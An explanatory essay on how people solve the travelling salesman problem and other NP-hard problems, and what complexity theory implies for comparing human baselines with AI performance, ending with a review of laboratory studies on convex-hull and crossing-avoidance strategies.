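# Human performance on NP-hard problems as the baseline for superhuman advantage

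## NP-hard problems, heuristics and the human baseline

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is the task of finding the shortest closed tour that visits every city on a map exactly once. Like many scheduling and packing problems, it is one of the NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that solves every case exactly without the work becoming unmanageable as the cases grow. Yet people draw short tours by eye in seconds, and psychologists have studied how they do it since at least the 1990s. The results bear on arguments about artificial intelligence, because if people already do nearly as well as possible on problems this hard, a machine may have little room to do better. Whether that follows depends on what "better" means, and on which people, under which conditions, set the standard.

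### Counting the tours

A particular map of cities is an *instance* of the TSP. Laboratory studies usually use the Euclidean version, in which the cities are points on a flat surface and the distance between two cities is the length of the straight line joining them.

A closed tour through n cities has the same length wherever it begins, so the starting city can be fixed. The other n − 1 cities can then be visited in (n − 1)! orders, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, and both directions have the same length, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours.

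For 10 cities the formula gives 181,440 tours, and for 24 cities about 1.29 × 10²². A computer that measured a billion tours a second would finish the 10-city list in under a thousandth of a second, but would need about 400,000 years to finish the 24-city list.

### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists draw the line between manageable and unmanageable growth at polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below the length of the input raised to some fixed power. *P ?= NP*, a 2017 survey by Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, contrasts this with exponential growth. For an input of length n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰.

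The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a tour of this map shorter than 100 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone who has such a tour can prove it by adding up the legs. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield a polynomial-time method for everything in NP. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard. Adding up the legs is not enough to check a proposed solution, because it gives the tour's length but does not show that no shorter tour exists.

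Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports those proofs and still calls P ≠ NP a conjecture.

An instance with a huge number of possible tours is not necessarily hard. NP-hardness concerns methods that must work on every instance, however large, and many instances can be solved without listing every tour. The program Concorde finds tours that are provably the shortest. It starts with a relaxed version of the problem in which a tour may include a fraction of a leg. This version is quick to solve, and no real tour can be shorter than its solution. Concorde then adds constraints that rule out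 invalid answers, such as two separate loops in place of one tour. If it is still unclear whether a leg belongs in the tour, the program splits the problem into two cases, one with the leg and one without. It drops any case that cannot produce a tour as short as one already found. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes an instance from chip design that researchers solved this way in 2005 and 2006.

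### Heuristics and the optimality gap

A *heuristic* is a method that usually gives a good answer quickly but does not guarantee the best one. The simplest for the TSP is nearest neighbour, in which the salesman always goes to the closest unvisited city and returns home at the end.

A small invented example shows how the nearest-neighbour heuristic can go wrong. Four cities lie on a straight road, with home at kilometre 0 and the others 1 km east, 5 km east and 2 km west of it. The traveller goes first to the nearest city, at 1 km. From there the western city is 3 km away and the far eastern one 4 km, so the traveller goes west next, then to the far eastern city, then home. This tour is 1 + 3 + 7 + 5 = 16 km long. Visiting both eastern cities first, then the western one, and returning home takes 14 km.

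The *optimality gap* expresses that loss as a percentage of the best possible length:

gap = 100 × (length of the tour − length of the shortest tour) / length of the shortest tour.

Here the gap is 100 × 2/14, or about 14 per cent. A gap of zero means the tour is optimal, so no solver can go below zero.

MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, gave people instances of 10 and 20 points. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, used instances of up to 24 cities. They found average gaps from the optimal tour length of roughly 6 to 11 per cent, in tours that took people between 3.5 and 8.7 seconds to draw. An instance with 24 cities has about 10²² possible tours, far too many to examine in that time, so people must be using some heuristic, and a fairly good one.

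### Three ways to measure an advantage

A machine can beat a person at the TSP by finding better solutions to the same instance, handling larger instances in the same time, or reaching the same quality in less time. The comparison between the same two solvers can differ greatly depending on which measure is used.

In a hypothetical example, a person takes 10 seconds to draw a 103 km tour of 20 cities, which is 3 per cent longer than the shortest tour of 100 km. A program finds the shortest tour within the same 10 seconds. It can also find a tour within 3 per cent of the shortest in a thousandth of a second, and the time it needs for that quality grows in proportion to the number of cities.

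| Measure | Held fixed | Person | Program | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better solutions | 20 cities, 10 seconds | 103 km | 100 km | 3 km |
| Larger instances | 10 seconds, 3% gap | 20 cities | 200,000 cities | 10,000 times |
| Less time | 20 cities, 3% gap | 10 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 10,000 times |

On the first measure, the program is barely ahead, and it can't extend its lead on this map because no tour can be shorter than 100 km. The two solvers look nearly equal if we compare only tour lengths, but they wouldn't seem so to someone with 200,000 addresses to visit.

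The last two advantages are equal only because of the growth rate chosen for the program's running time. If a solver measures every possible tour, a faster computer lets it handle very few extra cities. Going from 24 cities to 25 multiplies the number of tours by 24, going to 26 multiplies it by 25, and going to 27 multiplies it by 26. A computer 10,000 times faster could therefore solve 26 cities in the time the original took to solve 24, but not 27. Speed is therefore little guide to the size of instance a solver can handle unless we also know how steeply the work grows for its method.

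### What a human baseline must specify

A *human baseline* is the human result against which a machine is compared, together with the people, time, tools and incentives that produced it. Published comparisons often omit these details. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) lists studies that do not report how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied. One claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images was based on a single human annotator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems in chemistry and biology, gives a developer's report no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the original benchmark paper.

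The TSP experiment by Yan and colleagues is unusually well documented, and it shows how much the experimental details matter. Users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat played on their own devices in 2023. The final data cover 1,107 people and more than 20 million tours of 150,000 maps. Players had two seconds per city, and one unfinished tour voided a block of 40. They got no feedback on tour length. Those near the top of the weekly count of completed blocks won prizes of 25 yuan, and short tours earned nothing extra.

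Under those rules, the sensible way to win a prize was to finish many blocks quickly. On the 24-city maps, players had 48 seconds and used 8.7 on average. Their tours probably understate what they could do if shorter tours paid better, though the experiment cannot show by how much. It is also unclear whether these players were novices. They had no training and never learned how good their tours were, but they were very practised at drawing them, since 20 million tours among 1,107 players is nearly 19,000 each.

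The human baseline also depends on whether it uses the average person's tour or the best of many. Each map went to 139 people on average. Even at 24 cities, the shortest tour that any of them drew was typically within 0.3 per cent of the optimum, while the average tour was 11 per cent too long. That difference is larger than most improvements to a program could produce. However, at 8.7 seconds each, 139 attempts at a 24-city map take about 20 minutes of human work, and a comparison of speed should count all of it. The machine should likewise be allowed to make many attempts and keep the best.

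Recent tests of AI systems define the human baseline in different ways. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, uses ten members of the public per game, on their first attempt and without outside tools. Its baseline for each level is the upper-median player by number of actions, counting only players who completed the level. This sets a higher bar than the typical person's performance. The scoring also credits a machine with at most 1.15 times human efficiency, so if people need 20 actions and a machine needs 2, most of the difference disappears from the score. The designers chose the cap to stop one odd exploit from dominating the average. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the score can't be used to measure how far a machine surpasses people.

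*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing AI experiments, uses an expert baseline. Its 24 researchers had direct experience of their topics and were paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they began. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. They had the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so that their attempts would reflect their own judgement.

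Tools are harder to account for in a human baseline when the rules are looser. For one group of tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), people had eight hours to get the highest score they could, with access to AI tools, and the paper warns that the human scores may be too high as a result. In the TSP, a person using the solver Concorde has a gap of zero on any of the 24-city maps above. The human baseline on this problem can therefore be a gap of anywhere from 11 per cent to zero, depending on whether people work alone and unaided.

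Each of these also involves a choice between measuring what people do and what they could do. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving abstract visual puzzles, distinguishes performance from competence. Its average scores describe what a paid online worker typically achieves at a given rate of pay, and would shift with different incentives, tighter time limits or a broader sample. Competence is whether any person could, in principle, solve the puzzle, and it depends less on such conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* applies the same caution to people and machines, since the way researchers administer a task can mask an ability in either.

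### Two positions

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what it implies for machines. One position is that the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so even a far more capable solver gets only slightly further than people do. The writer Ramez Naam used a similar argument against the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 opinion piece from the investment firm Pebblebed, holds that hard problems will limit AI systems much as they limit people.

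The other position is that there is a lot of headroom, meaning distance between the human baseline and the best possible result. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that quotes Naam at length to answer him, defends this view. Aaronson writes in the 2017 survey that machines would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people inherited from evolution. Both camps can believe that P ≠ NP. The shared wall is mainly a claim about how large an instance a solver can handle, whereas large headroom could show up on any of the three measures.

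## What complexity theory implies for people and machines alike

In early 2014, Ramez Naam wrote two guest posts for novelist Charlie Stross's blog arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design successively smarter AIs, each in less time than the one before. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, recommended both posts but disputed them, comparing the question to a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

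*The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam's updated version of the first post, uses chemistry as its main example. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but calculating a molecule's behavior exactly is still impractical for more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, and even with the fastest, doubling the size of the system quadruples the work.

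Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is a problem of the same kind. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage a further 19 per cent, and the gains would keep shrinking, approaching one doubling in total. These numbers follow if every generation has the same time and equipment, and if the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Doubling the designer's capability then improves the result by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41, the next step gives √1.41 ≈ 1.19, and the factors multiply to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2.

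The ceiling in this model comes from the fixed budget. If each generation had ten times the computers, the ceiling would be ten times higher. Quadratic growth is polynomial, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on NP-hardness. Naam introduces exponential problems in the second post, with the TSP as an example, and suggests that raising intelligence may be one of them.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* rebuilds the argument as a chain of premises. In shortened form:

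1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Slightly larger instances bring slightly larger rewards, which stay small in the long run.
5. So even very capable AI systems will have only small effects.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises. The conclusion is stronger than Naam's. Naam thinks that digital minds are possible and that their arrival would be important, and argues only that they would not improve themselves almost instantly. The first three premises are about problem difficulty, where complexity theory has some definite results. The fourth is about stakes and could be false even if the first three were true.

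### Twenty more cities

If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for an instance of size n, increasing n by one doubles the work. A million is about 2²⁰, so a computer a million times faster can handle an n only about 20 larger in the same time. Even a trillion-fold increase, roughly the growth in computing that Naam describes, raises n by only about 40.

The answer is very different for other growth rates. The table shows the largest n a solver can handle with a million times more computation if its current limit is n = 40.

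| Steps needed | Largest n before | Largest n after |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 40 | 40,000 |
| n³ | 40 | 4,000 |
| 2^√n | 40 | about 690 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 40 | 185 |
| 2ⁿ | 40 | 60 |

The 1.1ⁿ row is exponential too, so the word "exponential" alone doesn't settle how hard the wall is.

The classic exact method for the TSP is close to the bottom row. Bellman, and independently Held and Karp, published it in 1962. It finds the shortest routes through every subset of the cities, starting with small subsets and building up. For each subset, it keeps only the shortest route ending at each city. There are about 2ⁿ subsets, n possible last cities and n possible next ones, so the work grows as 2ⁿn².

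On a map of 24 cities, the 1962 method takes about 10 billion steps, or ten seconds on a computer that does a billion steps a second. Measuring every tour would take the same computer 400,000 years. A computer a million times faster could use the method on 42 cities in ten seconds, if it had enough memory. Dallant and Kozma (2026) note in *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* that the memory the method needs also grows at about 2ⁿ. For 42 cities, it would have to store more than a hundred trillion partial results.

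Theorists have found this bound very hard to improve. *TSP Escapes the O(2ⁿn²) Curse* (2024) reports the first improvement in sixty years, but it leaves the 2ⁿ in place and gains only a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. But the bound is for maps with arbitrary distances. For the Euclidean version, researchers have had exact methods since the 1990s with running times whose exponent grows roughly with √n.

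### When the arithmetic applies

The figure of 20 holds for a solver that must find the exact optimum on the worst instance of each size, using the same 2ⁿ method throughout. Few practical tasks have all of these requirements.

Changing the method can matter far more than changing the computer. The number of steps the 1962 method would need to solve the 85,900-point instance that Concorde solved has more than 25,000 digits. Concorde has no good worst-case bound either, so nobody can promise that it will finish on the next map of that size. But its way of ruling out tours works well on many maps that people care about.

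Worst cases can also be very different from ordinary ones. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible settings. Gwern cites a planning program by the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen that turned a satellite-scheduling task into a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The program found a solution in 14.5 seconds, excluding translation time, and never had to undo a choice. Because such enormous instances can be easy, researchers measure difficulty separately from size.

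Exactness is often the requirement that takes the most computation to meet. By 2007, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was provably within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest. The WeChat players' tours averaged 11 per cent above the shortest on maps of 24 cities. The comparison is unfair because the world tour took far longer to find, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the best solver handles only slightly larger instances than people do.

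Gwern's argument from constant factors is weaker. Complexity theory ignores them, so two solvers can share a growth rate while one runs a thousand times faster. Gwern argues that better code and specialised chips could therefore let one agent handle inputs several times larger than another's. That is right for the upper rows of the table. At 2ⁿ, however, which is the case the objection describes, a thousandfold speed-up adds only 10 to n. Greater resources have the same limitation. Where machines have a large lead on NP-hard problems, most of it must come from better methods or from accepting slightly suboptimal answers.

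If P ≠ NP, the limit on solving NP-hard problems efficiently plausibly applies to brains as well as computers, so it doesn't show how they differ. People, like machines, accept imperfect answers, so the comparison depends on whose heuristics are better, as Aaronson's remark about imperfect heuristics implies. Aaronson adds that even a proof of P = NP might only hasten a robot uprising without guaranteeing one.

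### How close a fast method can get

Complexity theory also has results about heuristics. An *approximation guarantee* is a proof that a fast (polynomial-time) method always comes within a stated factor of the best answer.

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Break Traveling Salesperson Record* (2020) describes a famous example, Christofides' method for the TSP. The method first joins all the cities with the shortest possible tree. A round trip needs an even number of connections at every city, so the method then pairs up the cities that have an odd number, keeping the total length of the added connections as short as possible. The resulting tour is never more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest one, provided that the direct trip between two cities is never longer than a detour through a third, as is true of points on a plane.

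That guarantee has barely improved. In 2020 Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan reduced the 50 per cent by a tiny fraction of one per cent. Many researchers expect that a third is achievable, because of a conjecture about the relaxed problem that Concorde starts from, in which a tour may include fractions of a leg. The conjecture is that the shortest real tour is never more than 4/3 as long as the relaxed solution. *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) proves a guarantee of about 43 per cent, or a factor of 10/7, for one special class of instances.

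For some problems, polynomial-time methods can get as close to the optimum as anyone likes. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. A method from the 1970s rounds the values down to multiples of some unit, then finds the lightest set of items for each possible total value. A larger unit leaves fewer totals to consider but allows a larger error. For n items, guaranteeing an error of at most ε takes about n³/ε steps. With 100 items and an error of 1 per cent, that is 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second. An error of 0.1 per cent takes one second.

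The Euclidean TSP also has such methods, which Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell discovered independently in the 1990s. Arora's divides the map into nested squares and lets the tour cross their edges only at a few fixed points, which leaves far fewer tours to compare. The running time rises much more steeply with precision than it does for knapsack, so practical programs use other heuristics. Still, for any percentage above zero, some polynomial-time method is guaranteed to find a tour within that percentage of the shortest on every map. P ≠ NP therefore doesn't prevent polynomial-time methods from beating people's tours, however small the gap between those tours and the shortest ones.

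For the general TSP, however, where distances can be arbitrary, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within a fixed factor of the shortest unless P = NP. Suppose there are ten towns with roads between some pairs, and every existing road has a length of 1 and every missing road a length of 1,000. If the existing roads allow a round trip that visits each town once, the shortest tour has length 10, and any tour that uses a missing road has a length of at least 1,009. A method that always came within a factor of 100 of the shortest tour would have to return a length of at most 1,000 in that case, so it would find such a round trip whenever one exists. The same construction works for any number of towns and any fixed factor, and deciding whether such a round trip exists is NP-hard in general.

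Other problems can be approximated only up to a fixed limit. In MAX-3SAT, each condition rules out one of the eight possible settings of three true-or-false variables, and the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Random guessing satisfies 7/8 of them on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies every condition.

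| Problem | Best guarantee in polynomial time | What P ≠ NP rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack: most value within a weight limit | any error above zero | guaranteed exact answers |
| Euclidean TSP | any error above zero | guaranteed exact answers |
| TSP where detours are never shorter | just under 50% too long | guarantees below about 0.8% |
| Vertex cover: fewest points that touch every link in a network | 2 times the smallest | any fixed factor below 2 |
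| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the conditions | any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Set cover: fewest sets that together contain all n items | about ln n times the fewest | any fixed fraction of ln n below 1 |
| Maximum clique: largest group in which everyone knows everyone | only slightly better than naming one person | any substantial improvement |
| General TSP | no fixed factor | any fixed factor |

### What a limit means for ordinary instances

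The limits in the right-hand column apply to guarantees that cover every instance. Håstad's proof converts other hard problems into specially built sets of conditions, so a method that did too well on all of those sets would solve the original problems. The proof doesn't show how common such sets are among real scheduling tasks, and it has no direct bearing on instances of any one size. The theorem would still be true even if a program could come within 1 per cent of the best answer on every instance that anyone has ever met.

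Complexity limits don't determine whether people or machines perform better. Nobody has proved a performance guarantee for people, and a program without one can still outperform everyone. The theory does suggest that the room for improvement differs between problems. On the Euclidean TSP, people are already fairly close to the optimum, and machines can reliably close the rest of the gap. For maximum clique, the largest clique may be far larger than any that people or programs find, and there may be no practical way to tell. A machine could therefore far outperform people on that problem and still be far from optimal.

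### The AI-found results of autumn 2026

One row of the table relies on new work by an AI system. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists OpenAI's proof that guaranteeing any factor below 2 for vertex cover is NP-hard. The strongest earlier result without extra assumptions ruled out only factors below about 1.41. The new proof closes the question, since a simple method already achieves 2. The method picks any link that no chosen point touches, chooses both its ends, and repeats until no such link remains. The best solution must contain at least one end of each picked link, so the method chooses at most twice as many points as necessary. A companion proof shows that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than about 88 per cent of the optimum for Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Methods that guarantee this much have existed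 since the 1990s. None of the collection's headings in theoretical computer science concerns the other rows.

The results on running time are more awkward for the objection. Many arguments that NP-hard problems need exponential time relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes as the claim that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. A Claude model found the core of it on 16 October without human input, and OpenAI announced a similar result at the same time. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation existed by late November.

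The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's method differs from trying every setting. Even the better of its two versions is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Simpler methods may lower that number. The refutation doesn't supply a faster exact method for the TSP, but proofs that depended on the ETH can no longer rule one out.

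Smaller algorithmic improvements have barely changed how much extra computation helps. The subset-sum problem, a close relative of knapsack, is to decide whether some of n numbers add up to a given target. The classic method takes about 2^(0.5n) steps, and Fortnow lists a new one that takes 2^(0.49n). With a million times more computation, the old method can handle about 40 more numbers and the new one about 41.

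Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, also lists a faster method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points, which lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.99942. The 2024 improvement to the exact TSP relies on an equivalent calculation, so the new method probably speeds up the TSP slightly too. But it would reduce only the n² factor in the bound and leave the 2ⁿ factor unchanged.

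### What survives of the objection

The second of Gwern's premises fails most clearly, because programs routinely solve very large instances of NP-hard problems. The third also fails, because machines and people would perform similarly only if they used similar methods with similar growth in running time, and they don't.

Diminishing returns would hold machines near the human level only if people's solutions were already so good that small improvements took far more computation. A defender could restate the argument in these terms, since heuristics may improve quickly at first and then need much more computation for each further fraction of a per cent. Gwern agrees that the final fraction can take enormous amounts of computation. On the TSP, however, a gap of 11 per cent is nowhere near that point. On other problems, how close people are to it has to be measured, because theorems about worst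 cases can't settle the question.

The objection is stronger when someone chooses the instances to be hard. Pebblebed's article, by Keith Adams, proposes to contain AI systems with hard problems, as cryptographers do with attackers. An intelligent opponent may gain little here, since heuristics that work well on ordinary cases don't help against a well-chosen key. NP-hardness alone isn't enough, because a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to break, and a problem can be NP-hard while most of its instances are easy. Adams doesn't claim to know how to turn cryptography into AI safety, and the obvious difficulty is that an attacker doesn't have to solve the problem as posed. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how the US National Security Agency got around strong encryption by tapping cables, planting hardware and stealing keys.

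## Laboratory studies of route drawing: convex hulls and crossing avoidance

Psychologists have studied two questions about the Euclidean TSP that complexity theory leaves open: how people choose a route, and how much longer their routes are than the shortest. They have mostly had people draw routes with pencil and paper. Much of this work responds to two experiments that MacGregor and Ormerod published in 1996.

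### The 1996 experiments

In the first experiment, 45 people drew tours of 10-point maps. In the second, 20 people drew tours of 20-point maps. They worked in groups, chose their own starting points and had up to five minutes per map.

The *convex hull* of a map is the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. Points that don't lie on it are *interior points*. MacGregor and Ormerod kept the total number of points fixed within each experiment and varied how many were interior. Six of the 10-point maps had between one and six interior points, and the hardest 20-point map had 16.

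*A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) compares the results with three simple heuristics. One is nearest neighbour, run from every starting point. The other two start with the hull and add the interior points one at a time. Cheapest insertion adds whichever point lengthens the tour least, while the largest-angle method adds the point where the two new legs meet at the widest angle. The table gives average optimality gaps for the six 10-point maps and seven 20-point maps.

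| | 10 points, best tour | 10 points, mean tour | 20 points, best tour | 20 points, mean tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.9% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 11.5% |
| Cheapest insertion | 0.9% | (one tour only) | 4.1% | (one tour only) |
| Largest angle | 4.3% | (one tour only) | 11.0% | (one tour only) |

The best human tours beat all three heuristics, but they were the best of 45 or 20 attempts, while cheapest insertion was run once per map. The average person did worse than cheapest insertion at both sizes. A later article by the same team gives somewhat lower human gaps on the six small maps, averaging about 3 per cent, but the ranking is the same.

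MacGregor and Ormerod also compared people with random tours, and the average person's tour was shorter than 99.9 per cent of them. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a 10-point map has 181,440 possible tours, and a tour shorter than 99.9 per cent of them can still be longer than about 180 others.

### Building a tour from the hull

MacGregor and Ormerod proposed that people use the hull as a guide. The visual system picks out the boundary of a set of dots with little effort, and the shortest tour always visits the hull points in their order around the boundary. What remains is to decide where to fit in the interior points. Cheapest insertion does this as follows:

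1. Join the hull points in order to make a first tour.
2. For every interior point k and every leg of the current tour, from i to j, calculate the added length: d(i,k) + d(k,j) − d(i,j), where d is the distance between two points.
3. Make the insertion that adds least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no interior points are left.

For example, a unit square might have one interior point at (0.5, 0.2), near the middle of the bottom edge. The point is √(0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.539 from each bottom corner, so inserting it in the bottom edge adds 2 × 0.539 − 1 ≈ 0.077 to the tour. Inserting it in the left or right edge would add 0.482, and in the top edge 0.887. The procedure therefore picks the bottom edge and produces the shortest possible tour, with a length of 4.077.

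With two interior points, the procedure can miss the shortest tour. Suppose the points lie near the centre of the square, at (0.5, 0.45) and (0.5, 0.55). The procedure first inserts the lower point in the bottom edge (or, equally, the upper point in the top edge), because this adds the least length. The other point then goes next to it, for a total of 4.516. Visiting both points between the two left corners would give 4.445. The procedure misses this tour, and its own is 1.6 per cent longer, because the left side was not the best place for either point alone.

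MacGregor and colleagues built a sequential version of the model because people don't jump from one side of the map to the other as they draw. It sketches the hull as a guide, picks a starting point and a direction at random, and works its way around. At each leg, it finds the interior point that would add the least length if inserted there. If inserting that point elsewhere would add less, the model leaves it for later and moves on to the next hull point. Otherwise, it inserts the point.

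The model can produce different tours from different starting points, so its results vary, as people's do. On a 48-point map, 103 people drew tours with a mean length of 606, and the model's mean was 602. But the worst human tour was 697 and the model's worst was 644, plausibly because the model measures distances perfectly and people misjudge them.

### Which points make a map hard

If the hull takes almost no effort, hull points should add little difficulty, and difficulty should depend on the number of interior points. MacGregor and Ormerod measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about which points to connect. Disagreement rose with the number of interior points at both map sizes.

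Some of this follows from the number of possible tours. A map with n points, h of them on the hull, has (n − 1)!/(h − 1)! tours that visit the hull points in order. A 10-point map has 9 such tours if one point is interior and 60,480 if six are. People who follow hull order, for whatever reason, can therefore differ in far more ways on the second map.

The measure is also misleading for comparing maps of different sizes because, as van Rooij, Schactman and colleagues (2006) point out in *Perceptual or Analytical Processing?*, disagreement grows with the number of points even if everyone draws at random. As a share of its maximum, disagreement was 0.26 on the 10-point maps of 1996 and 0.22 on the 20-point maps, so by this standard people agreed slightly more on the larger maps.

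Lee and Vickers (2000), in *The Importance of the convex hull for human performance*, objected that the tight constraints MacGregor and Ormerod used to construct their maps might have produced the pattern. Lee and Vickers also argued that on maps of more than about 50 points, the number of interior points and the total number of points are practically interchangeable as measures of difficulty. Large random maps have few points on the hull, so the two numbers rise together.

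MacGregor and Ormerod replied that the pattern also appeared on 13 random maps, and that experimenters can build large maps with many hull points. But when they reanalysed their original data, they found that both numbers may matter, a weaker claim than their original one. Vickers, Butavicius and colleagues (2001) found that the number of hull points didn't determine how close people came to the optimum, but it did affect their speed and how much they disagreed with each other.

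MacGregor's team then varied the total number of points and the number of interior points separately, in an experiment published in 2004. On 20-point maps, the average gap was 5.8 per cent with 5 interior points and 12.2 per cent with 15. On 40-point maps it was 5.4 and 8.2 per cent. The effect of interior points was statistically significant and the effect of the total was not. This is the best evidence for the original claim, but it comes from only 21 people, nine of whom had the 40-point maps, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the total. The hull points also lay on a circle, well away from the others, which makes a hull unusually easy to see.

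Lee and Vickers were right that the instances matter. In *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem*, Best (2005) gave people the 1996 maps and random maps of the same sizes. With 10 points, the average gap was 2.7 per cent on the 1996 maps and 1.7 per cent on the random ones. With 20 points, it was 8.2 per cent on the 1996 maps and 4.1 per cent on the random ones. A human baseline for "20-city problems" can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on which maps are used.

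### Avoiding crossed lines

In 2003, van Rooij and two colleagues proposed a simpler account, in which people try not to cross their own lines because they can see that a crossing makes the route longer.

Crossings do always waste distance. Suppose a tour goes from A to C and later from B to D, and the two legs cross at X. Replace them with legs from A to B and from C to D, and travel the stretch between C and B in reverse. The result is still a single tour. The old legs had a total length of AX + XC + BX + XD. Going straight from A to B is shorter than going through X, so AB < AX + XB, and in the same way CD < CX + XD. Adding these together shows that the new legs are shorter than the old ones. (The only exception is when all four points lie on one line.)

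On the square, a tour that uses both diagonals and two opposite sides has length 2 + 2√2 ≈ 4.83. Uncrossing the diagonals leaves the outline of the square, which has length 4.

A tour without crossings must also visit the hull points in hull order. If a tour goes from one hull point to another that isn't its neighbour on the hull, perhaps through interior points, this stretch cuts the area inside the hull in two, with unvisited hull points in both parts. The rest of the tour has to reach all of them, and it can't get from one part to the other without crossing the cut.

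In the 1996 experiments, 449 of the 455 tours followed hull order, which MacGregor and Ormerod treated as evidence that people use the hull. Van Rooij's group objected that a tour without crossings always follows hull order. 444 of the tours had no crossings, so they would have followed hull order whatever people were trying to do. Only the 11 tours with crossings could help distinguish using the hull from avoiding crossings, and five of those followed hull order.

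The group then pooled 1,826 tours from seven experiments. Of these, 117 had crossings, and 45 of the 117 (38 per cent) followed the hull. Van Rooij and colleagues saw no sign of a tendency to follow the hull in this result, but 38 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. Five hull points in random order would match the hull only one time in 12, but that is not a suitable baseline because people who cross a line by mistake aren't choosing at random.

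They also noticed that in 16 tours, people had lengthened the route by curving around a line that a straight leg would have crossed. Some participants may have thought crossings were against the rules. If so, the rarity of crossings is weaker evidence of their insight into short tours.

### The 2004 reply

MacGregor's team answered that avoiding crossings doesn't by itself produce short tours. For example, the square with a point at (0.5, 0.2) has four tours without crossings, one for each edge that could take the interior point, and the longest is 20 per cent longer than the shortest. The team also generated 100 random tours without crossings for each of the six 10-point maps of 1996. The random tours' average gaps ranged from 15 to 21 per cent, while people's ranged from 0.8 to 3.8 per cent. Crossing avoidance therefore can't fully explain people's performance, but Van Rooij's group had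 never said that it did, and had noted that people might use both strategies.

Another experiment used a ring of nine points with a tenth inside, either at the centre or slightly to one side. Of 105 people, 76 drew one of the two shortest of the nine possible tours without crossings. If people only avoided crossings, all nine should be about equally common. The length added by inserting the interior point into the ring accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in how often people chose each tour. The team took this as strong support for the hull account, but with a single interior point, the tours without crossings differ in total length only by this added length. People who tend to pick the shortest-looking tour without crossings would therefore produce the same pattern whether or not they used the hull.

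In the third experiment, the team arranged some of the points along a smooth curve that people were likely to keep following, which made a crossing inevitable later. Of 101 people, 37 (37 per cent) drew a crossing, compared with about 6 per cent of tours in earlier studies. The rate was 48 per cent on a map where the hull was hard to see and 25 per cent where it was clearer. People evidently don't look far enough ahead to avoid every crossing, and a clearer hull seems to help them.

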